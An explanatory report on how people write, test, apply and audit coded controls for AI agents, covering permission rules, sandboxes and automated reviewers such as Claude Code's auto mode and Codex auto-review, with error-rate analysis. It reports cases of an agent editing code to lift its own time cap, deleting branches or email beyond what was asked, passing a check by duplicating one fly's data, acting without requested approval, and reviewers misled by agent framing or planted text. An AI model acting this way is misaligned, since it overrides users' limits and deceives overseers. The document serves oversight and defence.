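# Human supervision of coded AI controls and of mixed teams of people and AI agents

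## What are coded controls, and what do people do around them?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which plans and carries out steps toward a goal that a person has set. It can run commands, edit files, send messages or move money, whereas a chatbot replies with text. The firms that build and deploy agents want many of these actions to go ahead without human involvement, a few never to happen, and some of the rest to be reviewed by a person. Software does much of this sorting, and people have to write it, test it, decide the cases it refers to them and check afterwards what it allowed.

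The model inside an agent produces only text. To act, it writes a request in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies the details, such as the command to run or the file to delete. A program around the model carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then writes its next request. Each operation requested this way is a tool call. One task can take many tool calls, even if the user typed only one sentence. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study from the research institute Data & Society, point out that the user delegates judgement as well as labour, because the agent also decides how to do the task. They call the distance between what the user asked for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". Some of what happens in that gap is harmless, but some is overreach, meaning an action that goes beyond what the user asked for or authorised.

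### Instructions and coded controls

The easiest way to restrain an agent is to tell it what to avoid. A developer can put "do not delete anything on the shared server" in the model's input at the start of every task. The model usually follows such an instruction because developers train models to do so. But the user's request, the contents of files and the results of earlier tool calls also affect its output, and it will occasionally generate a request to delete something anyway.

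A coded control is a restriction that software applies to a model's tool calls. If a model requests a file deletion that the control forbids, the program that would have run the deletion checks the request first and blocks it, so the files stay in place whatever led the model to make the request. Passi and Singh similarly distinguish configuration from guidance, both of which a user can provide before an agent starts work. Configuration sets boundaries, such as the folders the agent can open, the outside services it can reach, its limit on computing time and the actions that need approval. Guidance covers the context, advice and partial solutions that shape how the agent works within those boundaries.

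A coded limit does little to restrain an AI agent that can edit the code. Passi and Singh recount a test of The AI Scientist, a system Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate scientific research. Users could cap the running time of its experiments. When some experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the cap, although it should have shortened the experiments instead.

Most of the coded controls that matter for agents are permission rules, sandboxes or automated reviewers. A permission rule allows a kind of action, forbids it, or refers it to a person. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, networks and systems the agent can reach. An automated reviewer is a separate model that allows or blocks proposed actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes all three in Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers. By default,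 the agent asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users can add rules that always allow particular kinds of tool call, confine the agent to a sandbox, or switch on an automated reviewer to handle approvals for them.

Permission rules and sandboxes are ordinary code, so they always give the same verdict on the same input. This is called deterministic enforcement. An automated reviewer relies on a model's judgement, so it can cover cases that no rule-writer foresaw, but it can also get them wrong.

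### The four jobs

People do four jobs around coded controls. They write the controls, choosing what an agent may do, what it may never do and what needs a person's consent, and putting those choices into a form that software can apply. They test each control before anyone relies on it, to check that it stops what it should and lets the rest through. They decide individual cases while the agent works. Afterwards, they audit the records to establish what the agent did and whether the controls worked. One programmer may do all four jobs, or a large company may divide them among developers, security staff and users. Some of these people work in mixed teams, where people and agents both carry out tasks and hand work to each other.

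The list resembles an older description of human supervision of automation, published by HFES, the professional society for human factors specialists. That description covers planning the automatic operation, programming the computer, monitoring the operation, diagnosing problems and intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. It does not include testing as a separate item, but a list for agents must, because nobody can tell what a model will do just by reading its instructions.

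There are two ways for a person to decide cases while the agent works. With a human in the loop, an action waits until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the agent acts without waiting for approval while a person watches and can interrupt. If the person does nothing, perhaps because they are busy or asleep, the action does not happen in the first arrangement but goes ahead in the second.

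Engineers were thinking about such degrees of control well before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, particularly through "human supervisory control", in which a person oversees a partly autonomous machine. The idea of levels of automation came from this work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to the book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the two engineers proposed the levels to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not. At one end of the scale, a person does the whole job; at the other, the computer does it without consulting anyone. On the levels between, the computer suggests an action, carries it out once a person approves, or carries it out unless a person stops it in time.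 The last two are close to what people now mean by in the loop and on the loop. Critics complained that the scale didn't help designers choose a level, but the book replies that its inventors never intended it to. A problem with the middle levels appeared early. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

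### "Clean up old branches"

In a small case that illustrates the four jobs, a user tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a project's code. Some branches exist only on the user's computer, while others, called remote branches, are in the repository that the whole team shares. The agent lists the remote branches, writes a pattern that matches certain names, and issues a command to delete every branch that matches.

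Anthropic adapted this case from its internal log of incidents, which includes a deletion of remote branches after an agent misinterpreted an instruction. The company says it wants an automated reviewer to block the command because the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches. No attacker is involved. The deletion also fits one reading of the request, which is part of what makes overreach hard to catch.

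The person who writes the controls could have prevented the loss without foreseeing this request. A permission rule requiring a person to approve every deletion in the shared repository would have given someone the chance to stop it, and a sandbox that let the agent read the repository but not change it would have made the deletion impossible. Both controls would also hinder a user who really does want to delete forty dead branches. An instruction to ask before touching remote branches would hinder that user less, but it would also be less reliable.

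Before anyone relies on such a rule to protect their branches, a tester can try it on a throwaway copy of the repository by giving the agent similarly vague requests. The tester checks that the control blocks the deletion of remote branches however the agent writes the command, and that it still allows ordinary tidying of local branches. The second check is easy to neglect, but it matters because users have a reason to turn off a control that keeps blocking harmless work.

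If the rule does send the deletion to the user for approval, the outcome depends on what the user sees and how closely they look. A prompt that shows only the command and its pattern doesn't show which branches match or whose work they contain. A user who has already approved dozens of prompts that day may not check, a decline in scrutiny known as approval fatigue. Someone who only watches the agent has an even harder task, because listing the branches looks harmless and the deletion can follow within seconds.

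An audit comes too late to save the branches, though the work on them may be recoverable if a colleague still has a copy. But it can establish that the agent treated a vague request as permission to delete, so that the rule-writer can fix the rules for future cases. Anthropic used its records in roughly this way. To test its automated reviewer, it collected real overreaching actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards.

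### What a supervisor needs

A company could fill all four jobs and still lose the branches. Passi and Singh build their argument on this point. They write that talk of a human in the loop can make it seem as though adding a person to a system is enough to make it accountable. They name four conditions that must hold before that person can do any good.

The first condition is knowledge. The supervisor must understand what the agent can do, what its limits are and how it tends to fail. The user in the branch case would need to know that the agent can reach the shared repository. The second condition, observation, means being able to see and interpret the agent's work, including its assumptions and intermediate steps as well as its final output. The third, control, means being able to direct that work, for instance by limiting the agent's tools, requiring confirmation for certain actions or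 forbidding others. The last is timely intervention, the ability to pause, redirect or shut down the agent, or reverse its actions, before errors compound.

Intervention depends on the other three conditions. A stop button is of little use to a user who does not realise that the listed branches belong to colleagues. Yet in the agent systems that Passi and Singh observed, builders put most of their effort into intervention and some into control, and neglected knowledge and observation. Passi and Singh attribute this partly to convenience, because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what an agent has done, and partly to a market that rewards smooth completion of tasks. They argue for the four-condition framework and illustrate it, but did not measure whether agents do less harm when all four conditions hold.

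They also sort supervision into three practices by when it happens. Steering means configuring and guiding the agent before it runs. In real-time monitoring, a user follows the agent's actions during the run, approves interim results or stops the agent. After the run, post-hoc auditing reconstructs what the agent did. These practices match fairly well the jobs of writing controls, deciding cases and auditing. The scheme has no separate practice for testing, which is a little odd because the laboratory the researchers studied was testing agents.

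Each of these practices is difficult. When steering, a user who gives too little guidance leaves the agent to guess, but spelling out everything removes the benefit of delegating. Naming each branch to delete, for example, is almost as much work as deleting them. Monitoring requires a person to interpret a fast-moving record while the agent continues to act. Auditing is often hard because there is so much to read. Passi and Singh cite an experiment in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two cities where U.S. presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, producing a log of 7,230 words. An explanation from the agents would have been quicker to read, but such explanations can be incomplete or false, so an auditor needs records that do not depend on them.

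Some of the fieldwork behind these claims took place in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists were evaluating how well agents do ordinary research tasks. The team turned parts of laboratory work, such as running an analysis or producing a plot, into repeatable tasks for agents including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Team members ran the agents under conditions fixed in advance and examined the outputs, logs and failures afterward, rather than watching the agents work. Passi and Singh sat in on the team's discussions and also interviewed people who build, use and study agents. This is qualitative research at few sites, and the fieldnotes they cite come from meetings with two members of one laboratory between October and December 2025. The research can show in detail how supervision goes wrong, but not how often.

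One of their cases concerns fruit flies. The laboratory had filmed flies while a small light switched on and off, and the agent's task was to compare how fast they moved in the light and in the dark. The accepted method is to compute an average for each fly and then average across the group. The agent instead duplicated one fly's data to stand in for all the others. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the values fell within the tolerance the team had set, and the team at first counted the run as a success. The researchers discovered the duplication only when they went back over the agent's steps, and the lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

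A check on the output alone would have passed this agent until it picked a less typical fly. Such a check has the same weakness in the branch case. If the agent's pattern happens to match only branches that everyone has abandoned, the repository looks the same as it would after a clean-up in which someone had asked each owner first.

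## How does a person's rule become an enforced control?

In 2026 an AI agent deleted a safety researcher's email, although the researcher had told it to "confirm before acting". This was only an instruction, and no software required the researcher's approval before each deletion.

Anthropic warns Claude Code's users that the software does not enforce such instructions. An instruction in the conversation can be lost even when an automated reviewer takes it into account. If a user writes "don't push", Claude Code's reviewer will block attempts to send changes to the shared repository. But the reviewer rereads the conversation at each check to find that instruction, and Claude Code condenses long conversations to fit the model's input. If the user's message is lost when the conversation is condensed, the reviewer no longer applies the instruction. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone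 who needs a guarantee.

### Specifying, deriving and enforcing

A rule such as "ask me before deleting anything in the shared repository" has to be processed before it can stop a deletion. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) divides this process into three steps. First, a person specifies a policy, perhaps by choosing from a menu or typing a sentence. The system then derives an internal policy that its software can apply. Finally, the internal policy is enforced when the agent requests a tool call.

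The survey covers policies that individual users can set, because a single policy fixed by a company will not suit everybody. In its example, a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines would obstruct a customer of a small specialist travel service, but would be too loose for someone who never wants an agent to share a passport number. The survey reviews 21 systems proposed between 2024 and early summer 2026, all but one of them described in research papers. The table lists the survey's categories for each step, from least user control to most, with the number of proposals in each. A proposal can fall into more than one category at the same step.

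| Step | Category | How it works | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | None | The user cannot state a policy | 5 |
| | Natural language | The user writes ordinary sentences | 6 |
| | Security labels | The user marks information as, say, private or public | 3 |
| | Multiple selection | The user picks from fixed options, such as "always", "once" or "never" | 5 |
| | Structured rules | The user combines actions and conditions from a set list | 2 |
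| | Arbitrary | The user can write anything, including a program | 1 |
| Derivation | None | The user's input plays no part | 1 |
| | AI-predicted | A model guesses the policy from the request or its context | 7 |
| | AI-compiled | A model translates the policy that the user stated | 4 |
| | Deterministic | Ordinary code translates it | 2 |
| | Exact | The system uses the policy as the user gave it | 9 |
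| Enforcement | None | The system relies on the agent to comply | 1 |
| | External | The provider of an outside tool supplies the check | 1 |
| | AI guardrail | A model judges whether an action complies | 3 |
| | Generated per query | A model writes new checking code for each task | 3 |
| | Generated from policy | A model writes the checking code once, in advance | 1 |
| | Non-AI automation | Ordinary code checks each action | 12 |
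| | User in the loop | A person decides as the agent works | 3 |

Six proposals accept natural language, but only one also uses it internally. In four of the others, a model translates the user's sentence into a stricter form. For the deletion rule, the result might be an action ("delete"), a place ("shared repository") and a decision ("ask"). If the model takes "anything" to mean files and leaves out branches, ordinary code will apply the wrong rule every time. A user who writes a structured rule directly avoids that risk but has to learn the format. AgentSpec is the furthest from natural language, since the user can write the policy as a program.

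Having a model predict the policy takes the least effort, and five proposals give the user no way to state one. But for the request "clean up old branches", a model could easily predict a policy that permits deleting remote branches. The system would then enforce the same misreading that makes the request dangerous.

Michael and Roesner identify three aims that recur across the proposals. Twelve systems try to spare the user effort. Eleven express policies formally, for example in logic or in a language with strict data types, so that software can check whether a policy is well formed. Twelve enforce their policies deterministically. They conclude that none of the 21 systems fully achieves all three aims. AC4A comes close because users can write sentences or choose from a menu, but it does not define its formal language and it leaves enforcement to the providers of outside tools. PRUDENTIA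 combines formal labels with deterministic enforcement but prompts users frequently. FORGE may be the one exception, since the survey lists it under all three aims without explaining where it falls short.

No proposal proves that its enforcement code is correct, though Michael and Roesner think a proof would be worth the effort because that code is a small part of any agent. Only six proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Two others learn from what a user allows or denies while the agent works, but don't let the user prevent or reverse what they learn.

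### What five commercial agents offered

In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested the permission settings of Anthropic's Claude chatbot and its desktop agent Claude Cowork, and of OpenAI's Codex, ChatGPT and ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser. They gave each agent a little access, such as to a Gmail account made for the test, assigned it a task under every available setting, and then revoked the access to see whether the revocation worked.

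The products tended either to ask for permission constantly or to hardly ask at all. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to grant approval in advance. In ChatGPT's agent mode, they could not set permissions for the remote browser, and the agent opened Gmail there without asking, although chat mode required permission for the same step.

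A setting's name did not always show how it was enforced. The Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval" for each permission. Under "Needs approval", Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log recorded that the tool call required no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They concluded that an automated reviewer sometimes made the decision without telling the user, and they found no way to turn it off except by revoking the tool. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. A draft does little harm, but a user who chose that setting would reasonably have expected to be asked first.

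Codex was more open about its automated reviewer, which had a visible setting that was off by default, though the setting applied to every tool in a session at once. All five products are closed source, so Michael and Roesner could only infer from outside how they worked, and the products change quickly. They found the companies ahead of the researchers in one respect, because most of the products let users edit their permissions over time. Cowork was an exception, since a session that had access to a folder kept it when the user returned to that session.

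### Inside Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code was not among the five, but Anthropic has described its auto mode in enough detail to follow a tool call from start to finish. Anthropic calls the automated reviewer in this mode a classifier. Auto mode was optional at first, but Anthropic said in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on individual and team plans would start in it from 14 August 2026, because it had found auto mode at least as safe as manual approval in tests. It is now the starting mode for terminal sessions and the VS Code editor on every plan. Scripted runs with no user present and sessions in organisations that apply Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still start in manual mode. Most people who have never opened the settings therefore now have a model reviewing their agent's actions.

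Many tool calls never reach the classifier model. Anthropic sorts calls into three tiers. The first contains calls to tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read files or search text, and calls that match the user's own allow rules. The second contains edits to files inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo through version control. Calls in both tiers run without review. The third tier contains all other calls, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project, and these go to the classifier. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, since such a rule would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

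The classifier works in two stages to save time and money. In the first stage, it outputs a single yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Any action it allows runs immediately. If it flags an action, it processes the same material again, this time with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. The second stage clears most of the false alarms but also releases a few harmful actions that the first stage had caught.

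In the original design, the classifier received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removed the agent's prose because an agent could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved the action. It also removed the results of tool calls because an attacker may have planted instructions in a file or web page. When Anthropic tried including the agent's prose and the results, the classifier did worse on a test set of real overreaching actions. When the classifier received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

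Withholding so much means the classifier cannot determine where a detail came from, such as whether an agent looked up the number of a job it is cancelling or made it up. Anthropic has since added the project's standing instruction file to the classifier's input. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes, Claude Code now also checks whether there are any and gives the classifier the result.

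An organisation writes its policy into slots in the classifier's prompt. Anthropic wrote the fixed parts, which explain how to work out what an action really does and how to recognise consent. The first version had three slots, for the trusted environment, the block rules and the exceptions. Anthropic has since split the block rules in two, which makes four lists:

- `environment` describes which repositories, storage and internal services the organisation trusts. By default the classifier trusts only the working folder and the shared repositories already connected to it.
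- `hard_deny` holds actions that the classifier must block whatever the user wants.
- `soft_deny` holds destructive actions that an exception or the user's explicit request can release.
- `allow` holds the exceptions.

Every entry is an ordinary sentence, and Anthropic suggests describing infrastructure the way you would to a new engineer. Michael and Roesner would call this natural-language specification with an AI guardrail. Such rules are easy to write but also easy to get wrong. An administrator who adds a rule to a list but leaves out the marker that stands for the built-in rules replaces the entire list. In `soft_deny`, that removes the built-in blocks on production releases and on overwriting a repository's history. An administrator can catch the mistake by running commands after each change that print the rules in effect and have a model look for ambiguous ones.

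When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to look for a safer route without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. Nobody can change these thresholds. If the user approves the prompted action, auto mode resumes. If an unattended run has nobody to prompt, Claude Code now refuses the action and lets the agent keep working, whereas at first it ended the run at the threshold. The change keeps a few false alarms from ending a long task, but it weakens what Anthropic had described as a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing for a forbidden result.

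### The branch deletion in auto mode

If a user in auto mode asks the agent to "clean up old branches", the agent first lists the remote branches. This command normally runs without a prompt because it changes nothing. The next command deletes branches in bulk.

Claude Code first checks the user's permission rules. If none match, the command goes to the classifier, because it is not a file edit inside the project. The classifier's first stage is tuned to block when in doubt, so it should flag the command. The second stage checks the block rules, then the exceptions, then the user's intent. One built-in block rule covers deleting lasting resources that the agent did not create during the session and the user did not name. No default exception applies. On intent, Anthropic tells the classifier that a request to clean up branches does not authorise deleting them in bulk, so the classifier should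 block the command.

The classifier can block the deletion without information about who owns the branches. Claude Code withheld the list of branches from it because the list was the result of a tool call. The classifier compares the command with the user's request, which does not cover the deletion. This is a sound way to catch overreach, but the same check would also block the deletion if every matching branch belonged to the user and was long unused.

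The user can lift the block by naming both the action and its target, for instance by asking the agent to delete two particular remote branches. "You can delete branches" would not be enough, and the approval normally covers only one action. It would have been simpler for the agent to ask which branches the user meant, but auto mode nudges it to keep working instead of asking clarifying questions.

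### OpenAI's guardrails, pauses and auto-review

OpenAI documents one set of controls for developers who build their own agents with its Agents SDK, a software kit, and another for people who use Codex. *Guardrails and human review* describes the first set. A guardrail is an automatic check on an agent's input or output, or on what a tool receives and returns. In one example, a customer-support agent's guardrail stops requests for help with maths homework. The check can finish before the agent starts, or it can run alongside the agent to save time, in which case the agent may already be working when the check finishes.

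Human review works by pausing the run. The developer marks a tool, such as one that cancels orders, as needing approval. When the model requests that tool, the kit records an interruption instead of running it and gives the developer's application the run's saved state. The application gets a decision from a person or a policy and resumes the same run from that state. The decision can come much later, because the application can store the state.

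These checks cover less than a developer might assume. When several agents work in a chain, input guardrails run only for the first agent and output guardrails only for the agent that gives the final answer, so neither would check a deletion made by an agent in the middle. OpenAI therefore tells developers to put the check next to the tool that performs the action. Applications built with the kit also do not inherit Codex's automated reviewer, so developers who want one have to add it.

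Codex relies first on a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a separate approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask before going beyond the sandbox's limits. By default in mid-2026, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands had no network access and could write only in the current workspace, and requests to exceed those limits went to the user. If the folder was not under version control, which lets a user undo changes, Codex recommended read-only access.

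A user or company can send those requests to an automated reviewer instead. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays the same. The reviewer is a second Codex agent that considers only requests to cross the boundary. It can approve low-risk and medium-risk actions if the policy allows them. A high-risk action also needs enough authorisation from the user, and the reviewer refuses critical-risk ones. After three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, Codex ends the agent's current turn. The user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks the retry and can refuse it again.

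Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that they use a second agent because training pushes the main agent to finish the task, so it may treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. They illustrate the workload with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox contained 9,280, and the second agent reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and refusing seven. The main agent found a safer route after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 actions.

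OpenAI's staff work under stricter settings than the product's defaults. OpenAI turns on auto-review, requires the sandbox, and allows network connections to expected destinations but requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

In the branch case, a Codex agent with default settings could not delete a remote branch on its own, because the command needs network access. Even deleting a local branch would probably lead to an approval request, since the folder where Git keeps its records is read-only. With auto-review on, the request would go to a reviewer that, unlike Claude Code's, receives the agent's visible messages and the results of tool calls, though not the agent's hidden reasoning. It could read the list of branches and notice names that belong to colleagues, but it would also be more exposed to the agent's framing and to hostile text in those results. Anthropic's tests supported withholding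 this material, but they involved a different model and policy, so they do not settle which choice suits Codex.

### When several rules match

A tool call often matches more than one rule. A company might deny every command for its cloud service while a developer allows one that only lists files. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A narrow rule has no priority over a broad one, so the developer's exception has no effect. OpenAI's Codex likewise applies the most restrictive matching decision for its command rules, with "forbidden" overriding "prompt" and "prompt" overriding "allow".

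This ordering makes mistakes fairly safe. If two people write contradictory rules, the agent does too little, and somebody notices. But people can't add an exception to a broad ban; they have to rewrite the ban more narrowly.

Claude Code's classifier uses a different order because it has to handle exceptions. Hard denials come first, and nothing overrides them. Soft denials come next, and an allow entry or an explicit request from the user can override them. Claude Code merges the entries that an organisation and its developers write. A developer cannot delete the organisation's entries but can add an allow entry that overrides one of its soft denials, so a prohibition that a security team meant to be firm is only a default if it is listed under `soft_deny`. For actions that must never run, Anthropic tells organisations to use a deny rule in centrally managed settings, which applies before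 the classifier evaluates the action.

### When a check fails or is unsure

A control also needs a rule for what happens when it cannot reach a verdict. It can fail open, which means letting the action through, or fail closed, which means stopping it. Claude Code and Codex mostly fail closed. Claude Code does not run an action if its classifier returns nothing usable or if the server that should review the action gives no verdict. Codex does not run an action if the review breaks down or times out, but it tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe.

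Claude Code uses ordinary code to check whether a shell command is harmless. In manual mode, it prompts the user when this code cannot fully parse the command or when the command is longer than 10,000 characters. A command that chains several others together runs without a prompt only if each of them qualifies as harmless.

A control that fails closed by asking a person works only if someone is available to answer. For unattended jobs, Claude Code has a mode that refuses every call that would otherwise cause a prompt, so the job neither waits forever nor proceeds without permission. The administrator then has to list in advance everything the job will need.

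Some checks only warn. When Claude Code screens a web page or file and finds what looks like a planted instruction, it adds a warning and still passes the content to the agent. That is reasonable for a check that will often flag harmless text, but it means any block has to come from the classifier.

### What rules and reviewers do badly

Deterministic rules are predictable, but they usually apply to the form of an action. A rule about a shell command compares text, and the same operation can be written in many ways. Anthropic tells users that such a rule covers the way the agent usually writes a command and is not a security boundary around the program. A rule against reading a file applies to the agent's file tools and to commands that Claude Code recognises, but not to a script that opens the file itself. A sandbox avoids this problem because the operating system enforces it on every process.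 But each new tool or destination needs configuring, and among the actions it allows, a sandbox does not distinguish a useful deletion from a disastrous one.

Rules also cannot account for circumstances their author left out. For example, sending code to a repository may be routine if the repository is private but a leak if it is public. People who tire of permission prompts tend to write rules that are too broad. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43 per cent allowed programs such as Python to run whatever the agent gives them, which has nearly the same effect. Trębacz and colleagues found a sizable minority doing the same inside OpenAI.

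A model can consider the destination, the likely damage and the user's words together, but it can misjudge any of them. Tests at both Anthropic and OpenAI found that reviewers let some harmful actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. It took a phrase such as "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes) as permission to overwrite the shared code's history. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI's red-teamers, people and programs that look for weaknesses, also found ways to mislead the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect systems of this kind ever to provide deterministic guarantees.

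These weaknesses suggest that code should block the few actions that must never run and allow the many that are plainly harmless, while a person should decide on the consequential actions that can be listed in advance. A model is most useful for checking the rest, where the alternative is an approval prompt that the user may not read or no check at all.

### A short permission policy

The following pseudocode policy for a coding agent working in a shared repository divides the work in that way. It is not specific to any product.

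```
FOR EACH tool call:

  1. NEVER
     if it changes this policy, the sandbox or the logs:    BLOCK
     if it sends passwords or keys outside the company:     BLOCK

  2. ASK A PERSON
     if it deletes or overwrites anything in the
     shared repository:                                     ASK
         show every branch affected, its owner
         and the date of its last change
     if the software cannot tell what the call does:        ASK

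  3. ALLOW
     if it only reads files in the project folder:          RUN
     if it edits ordinary files in the project folder:      RUN

  4. EVERYTHING ELSE
     send the user's messages and the call to the reviewer
     if the reviewer allows it:       RUN
     if the reviewer blocks it:       BLOCK and give the reason
     if there is no verdict:          BLOCK

IF a person does not answer a request:            BLOCK
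IF the reviewer blocks 3 calls in a row,
   or 20 in one session:                          PAUSE for a person
```

The order of the rules matters because the first rule that matches an action applies. If the "allow" rules came first, an agent whose policy file was in the project folder could edit it like any other file there. A user who wants 40 dead branches deleted has to answer one prompt if the agent deletes them in a single command, and 40 if it deletes them one at a time.

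The rule about deleting or overwriting is the hardest to turn into working software. In plain English it covers every way of destroying shared work, but a program that checks commands for certain words catches only the ways its author thought of. Enforcing the rule in the repository is more dependable, because the repository can block deletions from the agent's account however the agent writes the command. A person with a different account would then carry out the deletions that the user approves.

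## How do people test whether a coded control works?

People test a coded control by giving it actions whose correct verdict they already know and counting its mistakes. For example, if a rule sends every deletion in a shared repository to a person, a tester could try deletions in a throwaway copy and count how many run without a prompt. The tester should first check that the copy is isolated, because a misconfigured test environment can let an agent reach real systems.

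People test a coded control in five steps. First, they define what the control should catch. Second, they collect harmful and harmless actions and label each one. Third, they run the control on these examples and measure the false negative rate, which is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Fourth, they repeat the measurement on examples that the control's developers have not seen, because developers tend to adjust a control until it passes the tests they know. Fifth, they run the tests again whenever somebody changes the control, the agent or the environment.

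Enforcement of a permission rule is deterministic, so testers need only one trial per case. They can only estimate how often an automated reviewer goes wrong.

### Defining and labelling harm

The same deletion can be harmless or harmful depending on what the user asked for and what else the command does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two tasks in which Claude Code's auto mode allowed exactly the command the user had requested. In one, a compiled deployment tool also overwrote a source file, and in the other, a database update also dropped three tables. A person labelling the commands from their text alone would have marked both as harmless, so a test set built that way would have counted the reviewer's approvals as correct. The paper proposes running a command in a sandbox first and giving the reviewer a short report of what changed.

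A tester can also change a case by accident. To get auto mode's verdict on particular tool calls, *Ajar* (2026) used the agent's standing instructions to tell it to make each call. When the study put the same instruction in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call, presumably because its reviewer treats an explicit request from the user as consent. The study also got no verdict on calls that the agent declined to make.

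*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes in detail how people make and check labels. Yan built a system in which users set plain rules, such as "never delete anything", for any tool an agent might find. To apply that rule, the system must identify which tools delete things, so a language model infers this from each tool's name, description and list of inputs. To test the model, Yan gathered 538 tools and chose 120 for people to label, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people independently recorded what each tool could do, whether it handled sensitive data, and whether it affected anything outside the user's environment.

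The three labellers agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on the type of action and 0.89 on the other two questions, on scales where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They applied the definitions consistently, but their labels could still be wrong. They did not run the tools, so if a description left out the fact that a tool deletes files, all three would have missed it.

Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the model's instructions, froze the instructions, and tested the model on the other 100. It matched the people's complete set of action labels for 69 tools and their main label for 90. Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The rules failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools they should have stopped, and stopped 4 per cent of those they should have let through. When the system sent low-confidence classifications to the user, the first figure fell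 to 11 per cent and the second rose to 7 per cent. This helped only a little because the model's confidence was rarely low, even when it was wrong. Over ten runs, the model's action labels varied for five of ten difficult tools but for none of ten clear ones. Yan concludes that the model is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

People's definitions of harm may also change as they label. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this criteria drift: people need criteria to grade a model's outputs, but they work out some of those criteria only by grading. Michael and Roesner had a similar problem when they sorted 21 permission systems into categories. When a system did not fit, they refined the categories and rechecked the systems they had already labelled, and they checked every label again at the end. If testers don't recheck their labels,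 the early ones will follow different definitions from the late ones, and some of the errors they attribute to the control will come from their own changes of mind.

### Auto mode's error rates

In March 2026, Anthropic published tests of auto mode on three sets of actions. It measured the reviewer's cautious first stage alone and then both stages together.

| Test set | Size | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
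|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases of overreach | 52 | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17 per cent figure matters most for overreach, but it rests on only 52 cases, about nine of which the reviewer missed. Another 52 cases could easily have produced a different rate by chance. The Wilson formula, a standard way to calculate a 95 per cent interval for a proportion, shows how different. Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of cases, and *z* is 1.96:

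```
p = 9/52 = 0.173     n = 52     z = 1.96

 p + z²/2n  ±  z × √( p(1−p)/n + z²/4n² )
 ----------------------------------------  =  0.094 to 0.297
                1 + z²/n
```

The result is therefore compatible with a reviewer that misses anywhere from about 9 to about 30 per cent of such actions. Anthropic would need roughly 200 cases to halve the width of that interval. These are slow to collect because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody has to notice.

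The interval allows for chance but not for how Anthropic chose and used the cases. The set contains no overreach that went unnoticed, because somebody had refused or flagged every action in it. Anthropic also used the set to tune the first stage and to compare designs, which probably makes the 17 per cent somewhat optimistic. The synthetic set is large enough to give a narrow interval, about 4 to 7 per cent, but generated leaks may not resemble those in real work.

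Harmful actions are also rare, which affects how often a block is justified. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls, of which 10 are harmful, and the reviewer has the error rates that Anthropic measured:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | about 8 | about 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 40 | about 9,950 | 9,990 |

Only about 8 of the 48 blocks, or one in six, stop a harmful action. If harmful actions were ten times as common, about two-thirds of the blocks would. The first stage alone would catch one more harmful action but would also block about 850 harmless ones, so Anthropic added the second stage.

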